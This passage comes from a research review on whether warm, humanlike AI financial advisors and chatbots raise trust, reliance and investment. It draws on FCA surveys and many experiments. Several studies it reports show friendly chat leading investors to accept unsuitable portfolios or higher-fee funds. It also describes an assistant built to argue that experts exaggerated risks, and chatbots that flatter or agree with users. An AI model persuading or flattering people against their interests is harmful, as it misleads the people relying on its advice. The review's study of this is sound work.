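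Fewer people were willing to hand over control. Only 36% said they would probably or definitely use an AI that made recommendations, and 20% said they would use one that acted alone within goals they had set. The FCA estimates that this 20% represents 11 million adults.

Younger investors are more trusting. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, 47% trusted television and radio, and 29% trusted social media influencers. Although 73% knew AI could give inaccurate information and 86% understood the need to check its sources, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on what an AI told them.

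If 86% accept that they should check sources and 38% would rely on AI alone, at least 24% must hold both views. Some may mean that they would check only the sources the AI cites. But the overlap suggests that most of these investors already know that AI makes mistakes, and that some would still rely on it after a general warning.

Many young investors were also wrong about how they were protected if the advice was bad. Almost half (44%) believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. About a third (32%) thought they could get compensation through Britain's official schemes, but these don't cover advice from a general-purpose chatbot. In the larger survey, people who used AI for personal finance were the most mistaken. When asked what they could do if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad investment advice, 41% of them chose at least one remedy that doesn't exist, compared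 with 21% of all respondents.

This mistake can cause overreliance even in people who judge a chatbot's accuracy correctly. In the earlier example, where right advice gained £100 and wrong advice lost £300, the break-even accuracy was 75%. Someone who wrongly expects to recover £200 of the loss will think it is 50%. If the chatbot is right 65% of the time, she will expect to gain an average of £30 each time she follows its advice, but will lose an average of £40. Telling her how accurate the chatbot is won't help, because she already knows.

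The surveys can't show whether people's trust is too high overall. The 56% figure is the share of young investors who trust AI tools, and it doesn't measure how often they expect the tools to be right. To measure calibration, researchers would have to ask people how often they expect a particular model to be right about a particular kind of question, then test the model on those questions. Neither survey compared friendly chatbots with plain ones, so the trust they measured could come from accuracy, convenience, familiarity or tone.

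### Why people might prefer a less competent advisor

People don't always choose the advisor they consider most competent. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by Eric So of MIT with Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago. Participants consistently rated human advisors as more competent than AI. But they were less willing to tell a financial advisor about a problem caused by frivolous spending than one caused by a medical emergency. Eric So told MIT Sloan that embarrassed people are more likely to turn to AI for professional advice because they don't fear its judgement.

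The FCA's larger survey fits this account. Among AI users, 31% agreed that using AI more to manage money would spare them from discussing financial difficulties with another person. A chatbot may therefore attract people with embarrassing debts even if they think a human would advise them better. They may also tell it more about their finances, which could improve the advice. Neither requires the chatbot to be warm. A very humanlike persona might bring back the fear of judgement, although kind replies might reduce it. Comparing human advisors with AI doesn't settle which effect is stronger, and people who choose an advisor may not follow its advice.

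The way advice is written also affects how good people think it is. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 American adults to rate advice given to people in short invented stories. The researchers wrote three versions of each piece of advice, with the same facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning. One used the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, one used the structured style of a financial planner, and one used the informal style of an online forum, where people draw on their own experience.

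Participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten measures. The differences were modest, at 0.24 standard deviations for trust and 0.23 for willingness to rely on the advice. Most of them remained when the advice had no source label, so the wording itself must have affected the ratings. The forum style was the easiest to read, but participants thought its source was less knowledgeable than the AI and did not trust its advice more. An informal, personal voice did not make people more willing to rely on the advice, at least when they had no money at stake. But the styles also differed in structure and in how they presented the reasoning, which may have hidden an effect of tone.

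## Do humanlike robo-advisors win more trust and more money?

Researchers were making robo-advisors more humanlike well before language models could discuss money. They gave the programs names, faces and small talk, or replaced an online form with a chat, and measured whether people trusted the advisor more or invested more through it. The technology is now outdated, since most of these advisors followed a script of set questions and gave a recommendation that came from a simple formula or from the researchers themselves. But several of the experiments recorded choices that affected participants' pay, which are better evidence of reliance than ratings of written advice.

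### From a form to a chat

Hildebrand and Bergner tested their theory of turn-taking in four experiments with private investors. In the first, 307 investors answered the same questions about their finances and attitude to risk, in the same order. Some filled in a form, some used a plain chat window, and some used a chat that also displayed emoticons and replied to answers with phrases such as "Great, thanks!" On a seven-point scale, average affective trust was 3.27 for the form, 3.90 for the plain chat and 4.37 for the friendly chat. All three differences were statistically significant.

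More than half of the total rise (0.63 of 1.10 points) came from the chat format, without any friendly wording. No participants used a form with friendly wording, so it is unclear whether the acknowledgements and emoticons would have worked without the turn-taking. Participants also thought the firm cared more about their welfare after a chat than after a form. The average ratings were 3.22 for the form, 3.75 for the plain chat and 4.03 for the friendly chat, although the difference between the two chats could be due to chance (p = .17).

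The trust scale included the statement that the system had shown "a warm and caring attitude toward me". Someone could agree with this just because they noticed the emoticons.

In the second experiment, the advisor gave each of 309 investors a portfolio that matched their attitude to risk, and they chose how much of 100,000 virtual coins to invest in it. Users of the friendly chat invested 62.7% on average, compared with 55.7% for users of the form. Chat users were also more likely to invest everything (19.4% against 7.8%).

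The stakes were low, however. Hildebrand and Bergner paid one randomly drawn participant 1% of any profit they made, so a profit of 8,000 coins was worth $80 to the winner but only about 26 cents to the average participant. Because the prize depended only on gains, someone who wanted to win as much as possible had nothing to lose by investing every coin. The chat made people invest more, but that was not a mistake in this game.

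### Unsuitable portfolios and higher fees

Hildebrand and Bergner then tested bad advice by offering 154 investors the opposite of the portfolio their answers called for. Cautious people got mostly shares, and bold people got mostly bonds and money market funds. Of those who used the friendly chat, 73.4% accepted the portfolio, compared with 40.0% of those who used the form. The gap was similar for cautious investors (71.2% against 38.0%) and bold ones (80.0% against 44.0%).

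The effect on acceptance of wrong advice is large, but the researchers offered nobody a suitable portfolio, so the chat may have made people more willing to accept any advice. The advice was also less clearly wrong for investors near the middle of the risk scale, where the researchers separated cautious investors from bold ones.

The fourth experiment had a clearer benchmark. Hildebrand and Bergner led 259 investors to believe that an ideal portfolio had 30% in actively managed funds. The advisor then recommended an unspecified higher percentage to beat the market, although this would mean higher annual fees. Before choosing, half of the participants also saw a prominent disclaimer warning that the advice might rest on partial information and that an automated system might be programmed to serve the company's interests. The table gives the average percentage each group put into active funds.

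| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| **Form** | 33.0% | 32.5% |
| **Friendly chat** | 44.0% | 39.7% |

Form users stayed close to the benchmark, while chat users exceeded it by an average of 11.9 points. If active funds charge 1 percentage point a year more than passive ones, the extra 10.9 points chosen by chat users who saw no disclaimer would cost someone with £10,000 only about £11 a year, but a firm with a million such customers would collect about £11 million a year.

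If people take friendliness as a sign of good intentions, the disclaimer should have weakened the effect of the chat. The effect fell from 10.9 points to 7.3, but the drop could easily be due to chance (p > .33). The disclaimer was also vague, since it described only what such a system might do.

The last three experiments compared the form only with the friendly chat, so they changed the format and the warmth together. The chat also took longer, an average of 288 seconds across the experiments, compared with 162 seconds for the form. People who spend longer answering questions may expect the recommendation to suit them better, whatever the tone. The results therefore can't show how much of the extra investment, or of the extra acceptance of bad advice, was due to friendliness.

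A later study did not find the same effect on trust. In *Differences in Investment Behavior*, Eichler and Schwab (2025) asked 165 Americans to evaluate scenarios with a static robo-advisor, a conversational one or a human advisor. Affective trust and perceived risk did not differ significantly between the three. But the small sample could have missed a moderate effect, and participants evaluated scenarios rather than talking with an advisor.

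### The dispute over names

Giving an advisor a name is simpler than replacing a form with a chat, and it doesn't change the format. In *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments*, Hodge, Mendoza and Sinha (2021) found that investors were more likely to rely on a robo-advisor's recommendation if it had no name, but more likely to rely on a human advisor's if the human had one. In a second experiment, investors relied less on a named robo-advisor when they thought its task was relatively complex, and more when they thought it was relatively simple. A name might therefore help a bank's assistant sell a savings account but not a retirement portfolio.

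An earlier working paper, *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments* (2018), links the first result to credibility. It also reports that when investors learned a recommendation had done worse than the alternatives, their reliance on later advice fell most for the less humanlike robo-advisor and the more humanlike human, the two advisors they had been readier to follow at first. People may forgive a humanlike program more easily, which would be a problem if its advice stayed bad. Or their reliance on it may have fallen less because they had less confidence in it to begin with.

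The gender of the name may also matter. Whitecotton, Samuels and Jordan reported in a conference abstract that people used a robo-advisor's advice less when it had a male name than when it had no name, and more when it had a female name. This could explain Hodge and colleagues' result, since their advisor seems to have had a man's name. Back, Morana and Spann (2023), in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, called their own robo-advisor Charles and cited Hodge's work as a precedent. If gender stereotypes are responsible for Hodge's result, it is weak evidence about humanlike design in general.

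*Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky on giving a robo-advisor a gender-neutral name. The 298 participants, all in relationships, imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a riskier fund and a safer one. Their partner, an unnamed robo-advisor, or a robo-advisor called Alex then recommended switching to the other fund. Participants were about as willing to follow Alex as their partner, and less willing to follow the unnamed robo-advisor. The difference was associated mainly with affective trust.

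Choosing between two funds may be a simple task, and the complexity result would then predict that a name helps. But the choice was hypothetical, and because the advice was always to switch, it was neither right nor wrong. With about 100 people in each group, any difference in persuasiveness between Alex and a partner was too small for the experiment to detect, which doesn't show that they are equally persuasive.

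Other experiments suggest that a name may have very little effect. When Reani and colleagues called their chatbot David instead of "bot#156", its average humanlikeness rating was 3.86 instead of 3.85. If the chatbot still wrote like a machine, a human name and photograph did not make it seem more human than the fully machine-like version. Only the version that also had a humanlike style scored significantly higher. A name may therefore need humanlike conversation to have an effect, which a scripted advisor of 2018 could hardly provide.

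Daria Plotkina, Havva Orkut and Meral Ahu Karageyim compared robotic and humanlike designs, including male, female and gender-neutral ones, in two experiments with American consumers. They conclude in Qorus' *The human side of AI financial advice* (2026) that people evaluate the advisor as well as the advice. The outcomes they list are social presence (the feeling of being with someone), perceived competence, persuasiveness and trust. These are all impressions, so they don't show whether a name or a gender changes what people do with their money.

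### A friendly advisor that people asked less often

A humanlike advisor can also reduce reliance by putting people off asking for help. Back and colleagues studied this with a trading game based on the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. They measured it as

*G* − *L*,

where *G* is the proportion of opportunities to sell at a gain that an investor takes, and *L* is the same proportion for losses. Someone who takes 20% of the first and 14% of the second scores 0.06. The tendency is costly when past losers are likely to keep losing, as they were in this game.

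Participants traded six assets over ten rounds and earned money based on the final value of their portfolios. In each round, the price of every asset rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Some assets were more likely to rise than others, but participants did not know which. The asset with the highest price was the most likely to have the best odds of rising, so the robo-advisor always recommended buying it and selling the rest. This advice could turn out badly in any one round, but it was always the best bet, so ignoring it was underreliance.

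The first experiment compared 96 people who could consult Charles, who had a humanlike picture and could make small talk, with 97 who had no advisor. The average disposition effect was −0.07 with Charles and 0.06 without, mainly because people with Charles sold more of their losing assets. They also earned slightly more, €7.57 against €7.39. Participants still missed much of the possible benefit, since the best strategy would have produced an average disposition effect of −0.45. The experiment shows that good advice helped, but it doesn't show that a humanlike advisor gives it more effectively, because the other group had no advice.

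A second experiment, with 388 participants after exclusions, made that comparison by giving some people Charles and others a plain button that displayed the same recommendations. People asked Charles for advice 3.1 times on average but pressed the button 5.5 times, and 29.5% never asked Charles, while 12.5% never pressed the button. When people had to ask for advice, the disposition effect was −0.05 with Charles and −0.11 with the button. Charles's disadvantage disappeared when both versions gave the advice automatically in every round (−0.13 with Charles and −0.11 with the button), though the evidence for this change is weak (p < .1). When people had to ask, average pay was almost the same with Charles (€12.29) as with the button (€12.24).

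Back and colleagues suggest that asking a humanlike advisor for help feels more like admitting incompetence or giving up control. Similar discomfort may lead embarrassed people to choose AI over a human advisor. NIM's *Do Anthropomorphic Chatbots Influence our Financial Decision-Making?* reports similar results from experiments on microcredit investment, in which a chatbot's social presence increased trust but could also have a negative effect if users felt observed.

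A simpler explanation is that typing a request takes more effort than pressing a button. Back and colleagues reject it because the total number of messages to Charles, including small talk and other questions, did not differ significantly from the number of button presses. But people may enjoy typing a greeting and still find it tedious to type "advice" every round. A fairer test would give both advisors the same button.

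An earlier version of the paper, *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?* (2021), reports a different second experiment, which also compared a humanlike advisor with a button. People again asked the humanlike advisor less often, but were more likely to follow its advice once they had it. Because they ask less often, they could still act on its advice fewer times overall. For example, if people press a button in five rounds and follow 60% of the advice, they act on it three times. If they ask a humanlike advisor in only three rounds and follow 80% of its advice, they act on it 2.4 times.

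Reluctance to ask for advice matters most for an assistant inside a banking app, which users can easily ignore. Someone who opens a general chatbot to ask about a pension has already decided to seek advice, so the only remaining effect is on whether they follow it.

### More trust does not always mean more investment

Adam, Toutaoui and colleagues (2019), in *Investment Decisions with Robo-Advisors*, also found that humanlike design increased investment. In an online experiment with 278 participants, verbal and visual humanlike cues raised social presence, which was associated with larger investments. The researchers also tested personalised anchors, which are suggested figures that pull people's own figures towards them. The anchors increased investment both directly and through social presence, so part of their effect came from what the advisor recommended rather than how human it seemed.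 Adam and colleagues regard larger investments as an improvement because many people invest too little, but the same influence could harm someone who already has enough in risky assets.

Morana, Gnewuch and colleagues (2020) found a weaker result in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Investment Decision-Making with Robo-Advisor Chatbots*. In their laboratory experiment with 183 participants, a more humanlike design affected social presence, but there was no evidence that social presence directly made people more likely to follow the recommendation. They did find an indirect effect, in which social presence was associated with more trust, and more trust with greater willingness to follow the recommendation.

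This kind of indirect effect is weaker evidence than it may seem. Researchers estimate it by multiplying the strength of the link between design and trust by the strength of the link between trust and investing, but they randomly assign only the design. Someone who finds investing exciting may trust the advisor more and also be more willing to invest, even if neither causes the other.

In *Eye Contact Matters for Consumer Trust*, Kaiser, Schallner and Manewitsch (2023) randomly assigned 4,500 Americans to nine versions of an investment consultation, with a human actress, various robots or a text-based website. Participants' pay depended partly on how their chosen investment performed in a simulation. When a robot made eye contact, people rated it 0.13 to 0.22 points higher on seven-point scales for trust, competence, liking, satisfaction and willingness to recommend it. People who trusted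 their advisor more also tended to invest more. Yet those who had eye contact with a robot did not invest significantly more than those who had none. The first two findings alone could have suggested that eye contact raised investment.

The robots did affect a different decision, which was whether to let a machine manage one's money. People who had consulted a robot were slightly more likely to do so than people who had used the website. The robots could speak and the website could not, so this comparison again does not isolate the effect of humanlike appearance.

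A humanlike description can increase social presence without increasing trust. In *Simulating the Effects of Social Presence on Trust, Privacy Concerns & Usage* (2020), Ng, Coopamootoo and colleagues had 410 people in Britain read about one of two imaginary banking chatbots. Both were secure, accurate and easy to use. XRO23 was purely technical, while Emma was polite, responded to users' feelings and offered encouragement such as "You're doing great, carry on". The median social presence score was 16 for Emma and 10 for XRO23, on a scale from 5 to 35. Trust and privacy concerns did not differ significantly between the two groups.

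Participants were less willing to give Emma their account number, sort code and payment details, but more comfortable letting her link to their bank account and recommend ways to save. The last two results are less reliable (p = .042 and .024) because Ng and colleagues tested twelve such tasks and would expect some differences by chance. The differences for account numbers and sort codes were much clearer (p < .001 for each). Nobody talked to Emma, so the experiment measures reactions to the idea of an emotional banking chatbot, and some participants may have disliked the idea more than they would dislike using one.

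### Why do the results conflict?

The experiments differ in what they changed, what people had at stake and what the researchers counted as success. The table compares five of them. For the trading game, it covers only the participants who had to ask for advice.

| Experiment | Comparison | Money at stake | Trust | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hildebrand and Bergner, 309 private investors | Friendly chat or form | Chance of a prize | Higher with the chat | Chat users invested more |
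| Kaiser and colleagues, 4,500 Americans | Robot with or without eye contact | Pay linked to a simulated investment | Slightly higher with eye contact | No significant difference in investment |
| Back and colleagues, 191 participants from a university | Charles or a button | Earnings from trading | No significant difference | People asked Charles less often |
| Hermann and Alberhasky (reported by Dolan), 298 people in relationships | Partner, Alex or an unnamed robo-advisor | None | Higher for Alex than for the unnamed advisor | More willing to follow Alex than the unnamed advisor |
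| Ng and colleagues, 410 people in Britain | Description of Emma or XRO23 | None | No significant difference | Less willing to give Emma account details |

Whether real money was at stake does not explain why the results conflict. The experiments with Alex and Emma involved no real money, yet people trusted Alex more than an unnamed advisor and did not trust Emma more than XRO23. Participants who could win a prize invested more after a friendly chat, but those whose pay depended on a simulated investment did not invest more after eye contact. All the payments were small compared with people's savings, so none of the experiments shows what would happen with a pension at stake.

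Experience doesn't explain the difference well either. In Reani and colleagues' data, perceived humanlikeness was less strongly correlated with trust among people who rated their own financial knowledge highly. This suggests that private investors would be harder to influence than university participants, but Hildebrand and Bergner found some of the largest effects among private investors. People may overrate their knowledge, though, and the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

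Differences in measurement could explain much of the disagreement about trust. *Trust in Human–AI Collaboration in Finance*, a review of 114 publications, found that researchers define and measure trust inconsistently. Hildebrand and Bergner asked about warmth and care, on which a friendly chat has an obvious advantage. Back and colleagues asked about competence, benevolence and integrity, and Ng and colleagues asked whether the chatbot seemed suspicious or deceptive. A user could find an advisor caring and still doubt its honesty. These differences in measurement do not explain why the effects on money differ.

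The most likely explanation for those results is the size and kind of the change. Hildebrand and Bergner replaced a form with a conversation, added friendly replies and nearly doubled the time people spent with the advisor. Eye contact and a name are much smaller changes. Participants in the trading game also had to ask for advice, while Hildebrand and Bergner's advisor gave everyone a recommendation. An advisor that people enjoy talking to may be persuasive once it makes a recommendation, even if its manner discourages them from asking for one.

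Nearly every advisor built on a language model uses chat, so firms now choose between a plain chat and a friendly one. Among the experiments described here, Hildebrand and Bergner's first experiment compares the two most directly. Friendly replies and emoticons raised affective trust by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but the participants made no investment decision.

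## What happens when only the tone changes?

A language model can rewrite an answer in a friendlier tone while keeping its facts and recommendation the same, so researchers can compare two tones without also changing the format, such as from a form to a chat. Several recent experiments do this or come close, but most concern general knowledge, public spending or moral dilemmas. The largest one about financial advice measured how much participants trusted the advisor and how risky its recommendation seemed to them, but they didn't invest any money.

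### Do people agree more with errors, or with everything?

In the general-knowledge experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the estimated odds that people agreed with the chatbot were about twice as high when it was warm as when it was neutral, whether it was right or wrong. The odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing. In log-odds, the estimated effect of warmth was 0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones, which multiplies the odds by about 2.05 and 1.93, respectively. By the estimate for wrong answers, someone who would agree with a neutral wrong answer 40% of the time would agree with a warm one about 58% of the time.

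Only the first estimate was statistically significant, but one result can reach significance and another narrowly miss it even if the true effects are the same. With standard errors of 0.33 and 0.35, the 95% confidence intervals run from 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds for wrong answers and from 1.0 to 3.8 times for right ones. The estimates differ by 0.06. If they are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is

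√(0.33² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.48,

which is eight times the difference itself. The data therefore give no sign that warmth had a greater effect on wrong answers, but they can't rule it out, because the multiplier for wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.7 times the multiplier for right ones. Even a general rise in compliance is uncertain. When Yazan and colleagues analysed all the answers together, the estimate fell to 0.47 and was not significant (p = .077).

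Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly. Its estimated effect on accuracy was −0.29 (p = .347) on the questions the chatbot got wrong and 0.18 (p = .225) across all six questions. More agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers would not necessarily lower accuracy by the same amount. Each question had four options, so some people who agreed with the warm chatbot's errors might otherwise have chosen another wrong answer. The chatbot was also right half of the time, so a general rise in agreement would have helped on some questions and hurt on others.

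Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters most when people are uncertain. A friendly tone may sway a participant who is deciding whether to believe the chatbot or a website that contradicts it. If so, warmth should have a larger effect when the chatbot is wrong, because other sources contradict wrong answers more often, but the experiment was too small to test this.

The results also give little support to the idea that people check a friendly advisor less. A browser extension recorded which sites participants opened. On every question, 82 of them opened a site other than an AI tool, while 63 never opened one, so checking seemed to be mostly a matter of habit. Warmth did not significantly change checking, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven participants mentioned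 its warmth, and four of those counted it as a fault.

The only question about finance was which investment firm had committed $5 billion to a fund for India in 2025. No firm had, and the chatbot's wrong answer was BlackRock. A search can settle a question like this, but someone choosing a pension fund usually has to decide without knowing the right answer.

### A friendly assistant that changed fewer minds

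The same team found a different result when an AI assistant argued against human experts. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in Britain to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

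The assistant used the same prewritten arguments with everyone, but the warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. The researchers also varied whether it explained the arguments through the participant's own job, studies or hobbies. Without these personal explanations, warmth made the assistant less persuasive: participants' confidence in the experts fell by 7.2 points less than with the neutral version (p = .031). When the explanations were personal, the estimates imply that warmth made the assistant about 4 points more persuasive. The neutral assistant without personal explanations was the most persuasive of the four versions, though its lead over the warm, personalised one could be due to chance.

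The assistant's tone had little effect on people's decisions. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant, and warmth had no significant effect (p = .607). Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget approved it afterward. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without talking to an AI, so it's unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway. There was also no right decision, so none of these changes can be counted as overreliance.

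Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may make an argument less convincing by revealing an intention to persuade, and that emojis may look unprofessional in a serious discussion, but they tested neither explanation. Warmth and personal explanations also changed the length and readability of the answers. Once the researchers controlled for length and readability, the separate effect of warmth was no longer significant. Participants who thought the assistant competent were more persuaded by it, while those with more affective trust were less persuaded, but they rated their trust only after making the decision.

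The two experiments used similar kinds of warmth, so the effect of a friendly tone seems to vary. It may help a chatbot that answers people's questions but hinder one that tries to change their minds. A financial chatbot does both, for example when it looks up a fund's charges and then recommends moving savings out of cash.

Stronger displays of friendship can also put people off. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports an American study in which people rated simulated chatbots, some of which behaved like companions. Companion-like behaviour did not make the chatbots seem more humanlike or increase affective trust. Among older participants, it reduced liking, perceived humanlikeness and cognitive trust. When a chatbot made claims about its relationship with the user, ratings fell on all of these measures. A pension provider whose customers are mostly over 50 might therefore lose trust if its assistant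 acts like a close friend.

### Changing the cues and changing the perception

In finance, the main evidence comes from Reani and colleagues, who tested eight combinations of picture, name and style for their chatbot advisor. The humanlike style included a friendly tone and small talk. Participants followed prompts to ask the chatbot how to invest their savings, and it recommended an investment.

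Style had the largest effect on perceived humanlikeness, at 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Using a human photograph instead of a computer image added 0.20 points, and a human name added almost nothing. Together the eight designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in ratings, and the rest was between people who had seen the same version.

None of the cues significantly affected trust, yet people who perceived the chatbot as more humanlike trusted it considerably more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. These results may seem to conflict, but some arithmetic shows that they don't have to. Each extra point of perceived humanlikeness was associated with 0.40 points more affective trust. If that link were entirely causal, the humanlike style would raise affective trust by only

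0.29 × 0.40 ≈ 0.12 points.

Affective trust had a standard deviation of 1.15 points, so a comparison between the two halves of the sample could reliably detect only differences of about 0.18 points or more, and could easily have missed a real effect of 0.12. A bank that hopes to gain trust through design would also gain little. Changing everything at once, from the fully machine-like version to the fully humanlike one, raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.57 points, which would add about 0.23 points of affective trust.

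The correlation may not be causal. Someone impressed by the recommendation may rate the chatbot highly on every scale, particularly when answering all the questions in one sitting.

The reported link with perceived risk has the same weakness, and it is also more complicated than the researchers' summary suggests. They say that humanlikeness indirectly reduces perceived risk through trust. For each point of perceived humanlikeness, the path through cognitive trust did lower perceived risk, by 0.07 points. But the remaining association was positive, at 0.154 points, which leaves a total of

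0.154 − 0.070 = +0.084.

Overall, people who found the advisor more humanlike thought its recommendation was slightly riskier. The difference is tiny on a seven-point scale, but it's the opposite of what one would expect if a humanlike manner simply made investors feel safe.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more international experiment, which also found that humanlike cues change perceptions more reliably than trust. In it, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with versions of GPT-4o. Some versions had a human name and icon, used informal language and emojis, and varied their response speed as a person would. Some were instructed to be warm and empathetic, ask follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style. Combining the two sets of cues raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.39 points,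 about twice as much as either set alone, but had no significant effect on how competent or intelligent the chatbot seemed.

The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and a trust game with real incentives, and neither showed a general increase. A design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. Participants talked about everyday topics rather than asking for advice. A more sociable chatbot would also have differed in content as well as tone, so the experiment shows the effect of a whole persona rather than of tone alone.

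How humanlike a chatbot seems can depend more on the user than on the design. In an earlier study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 1,100 people in ten countries used the same chatbot in their own languages. On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, it scored an average of 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The gap of 0.69 points is nearly twice the effect of the most humanlike design, though the researchers grouped the countries this way after seeing the results.

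Humanlikeness is also different from warmth. When the researchers asked what made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of people mentioned how the conversation flowed, 23% how fast it replied, and fewer than 0.5% warmth. An assistant could therefore become more humanlike by replying at a natural pace without becoming warmer, and the results of an experiment on one quality may not apply to the other.

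### Who responds to an advisor's manner?

People who know more about finance have less need to judge an advisor by how it talks. Reani and colleagues asked participants to rate their own financial knowledge on a seven-point scale. The table compares people one standard deviation below the average rating with those one standard deviation above. Each figure is the change associated with one extra point of perceived humanlikeness.

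| Change in | Low knowledge (2.3) | High knowledge (5.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| Affective trust | +0.42 | +0.34 |
| Perceived risk, through cognitive trust | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Perceived risk, directly | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.16 |

The last two rows of the table add up to −0.05 for the low-knowledge group and +0.10 for the high-knowledge group. Novices who found the advisor humanlike saw its recommendation as slightly safer, while knowledgeable people saw it as slightly riskier. The researchers suggest that experts may take an emotional tone as a sign of salesmanship or weak analysis.

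This contrast is fragile because the effect of knowledge on the direct link with risk depends on the statistical model and was not significant in several versions. The paper's abstract also describes the indirect effect among knowledgeable people as positive, but the results show it was negative in both groups. Self-rated knowledge may also partly measure confidence. Someone who overrates her knowledge of investing would count as an expert here, though she may be the customer who most needs protection.

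The stakes of a decision may also matter. In a University of Washington student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su had 227 American adults read a conversation between a chatbot and a woman called Anna. Anna asked about either a security alert on her Google account or wearing a mask on the bus. In the high-risk stories she was over 60 and faced a more serious threat, and in the low-risk ones she was a college student. The chatbot answered in either a precise or a supportive style, and participants said how likely they would be to follow its advice in Anna's place.

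The supportive style raised affective trust by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (p = .044). It also seemed to lower cognitive trust by 0.26 points, but this could be due to chance (p = .079). Each additional point of cognitive trust was associated with a 0.63-point higher intention to follow the advice, compared with 0.08 for affective trust. If these links were causal, the supportive style would raise the intention by about 0.03 points through affective trust and lower it by about 0.16 through cognitive trust.

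Affective trust was related to the intention to follow the advice only in the low-risk stories, where each additional point of trust was associated with a 0.29-point rise in intention. In the high-risk stories there was no such link, while cognitive trust became, if anything, more important. This fits poorly with the *Money Doctors* theory that clients want a trusted advisor because risk makes them anxious. But Anna's problems weren't financial, and participants faced no risk themselves.

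The two chatbots in Su's study differed in content as well as style. The precise chatbot listed the steps to take, while the supportive one wrote much more, asked what was worrying Anna and offered her a personal plan. Participants rated the supportive chatbot only slightly more supportive than the precise one (5.69 vs. 5.36, p = .054).

A second student experiment suggests that people may be easier to influence when they are unsure of themselves. Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I’m a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, gave 108 people four moral dilemmas, such as whether a junior accountant should report her boss for misstating expenses. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the problem with a chatbot that recommended an answer roughly 15 to 20 points away, and then answered again. The outcome was the weight of advice,

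(*D*₁ − *D*₂)/(*D*₁ − *A*),

where *D*₁ is the first answer, *D*₂ is the second and *A* is the advice. It is 0 if people ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. The measure would suit financial decisions well. An investor who planned to put 40% of her savings in shares, heard a recommendation of 60% and settled on 45% would have given the advice a weight of 0.25.

The average weight was 0.26 with a warm chatbot and 0.19 with a neutral one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also did not rate the warm chatbot as warmer (4.04, against 4.37 for the neutral one), so the experiment hardly tested the effect of perceived warmth. Oleksa suggests that a modern language model may seem friendly even when instructed to be neutral.

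Among people who were less confident in their first answers, however, the weight of advice was 0.28 with the warm chatbot and 0.11 with the neutral one (p = .031). This was one of about sixteen subgroup comparisons, and roughly one would look significant by chance. The result still fits the suggestion that warmth matters most under uncertainty, and it is worth testing in finance, where many people doubt their judgement.

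People also wrote more to the warm chatbot, typically sending it three messages about a dilemma, compared with one for the neutral chatbot. Those who talked to it for longer did not follow its advice more closely. Even so, a financial chatbot that people enjoy talking to has more opportunities to recommend something. If people follow one recommendation in four, a chatbot that makes twice as many recommendations will lead them to act on twice as many.

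Knowledge of AI has less consistent effects than knowledge of finance. In the experiment with six factual questions, people who knew more about chatbots were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. In the Leiden experiment, participants who said they knew more about AI gave its advice less weight. But in the flood-barrier experiment, people with higher self-rated AI literacy were more likely to reject the budget, as the assistant had argued they should, even though they thought the assistant was less competent. The Leiden and flood-barrier experiments had no right answers, so their results can't show who relied too much on the AI.

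### Can researchers change the tone and nothing else?

A chatbot that shows friendliness by praising a question, acknowledging a worry and offering more help gives a longer answer than one that only states a recommendation. The extra length can make advice seem more thorough or make the important part harder to find. This problem remains even when the arguments are identical, as in the flood-barrier experiment. One solution would be to pad the neutral answers with irrelevant, unemotional text so that both versions are equally long.

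Praise and agreement are also easy to confuse. An investor whose chatbot calls her plan thoughtful may come to believe that the plan is sound. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the two, using chatbots that were either complimentary or neutral and that either adapted their position to the user's or kept it. The complimentary chatbot that adapted its position called a worry about self-driving cars "a very thoughtful concern". The one that kept its position could offer similar praise without changing its view. A financial chatbot could likewise praise a client's research and still advise her against putting all her savings in one company's shares.

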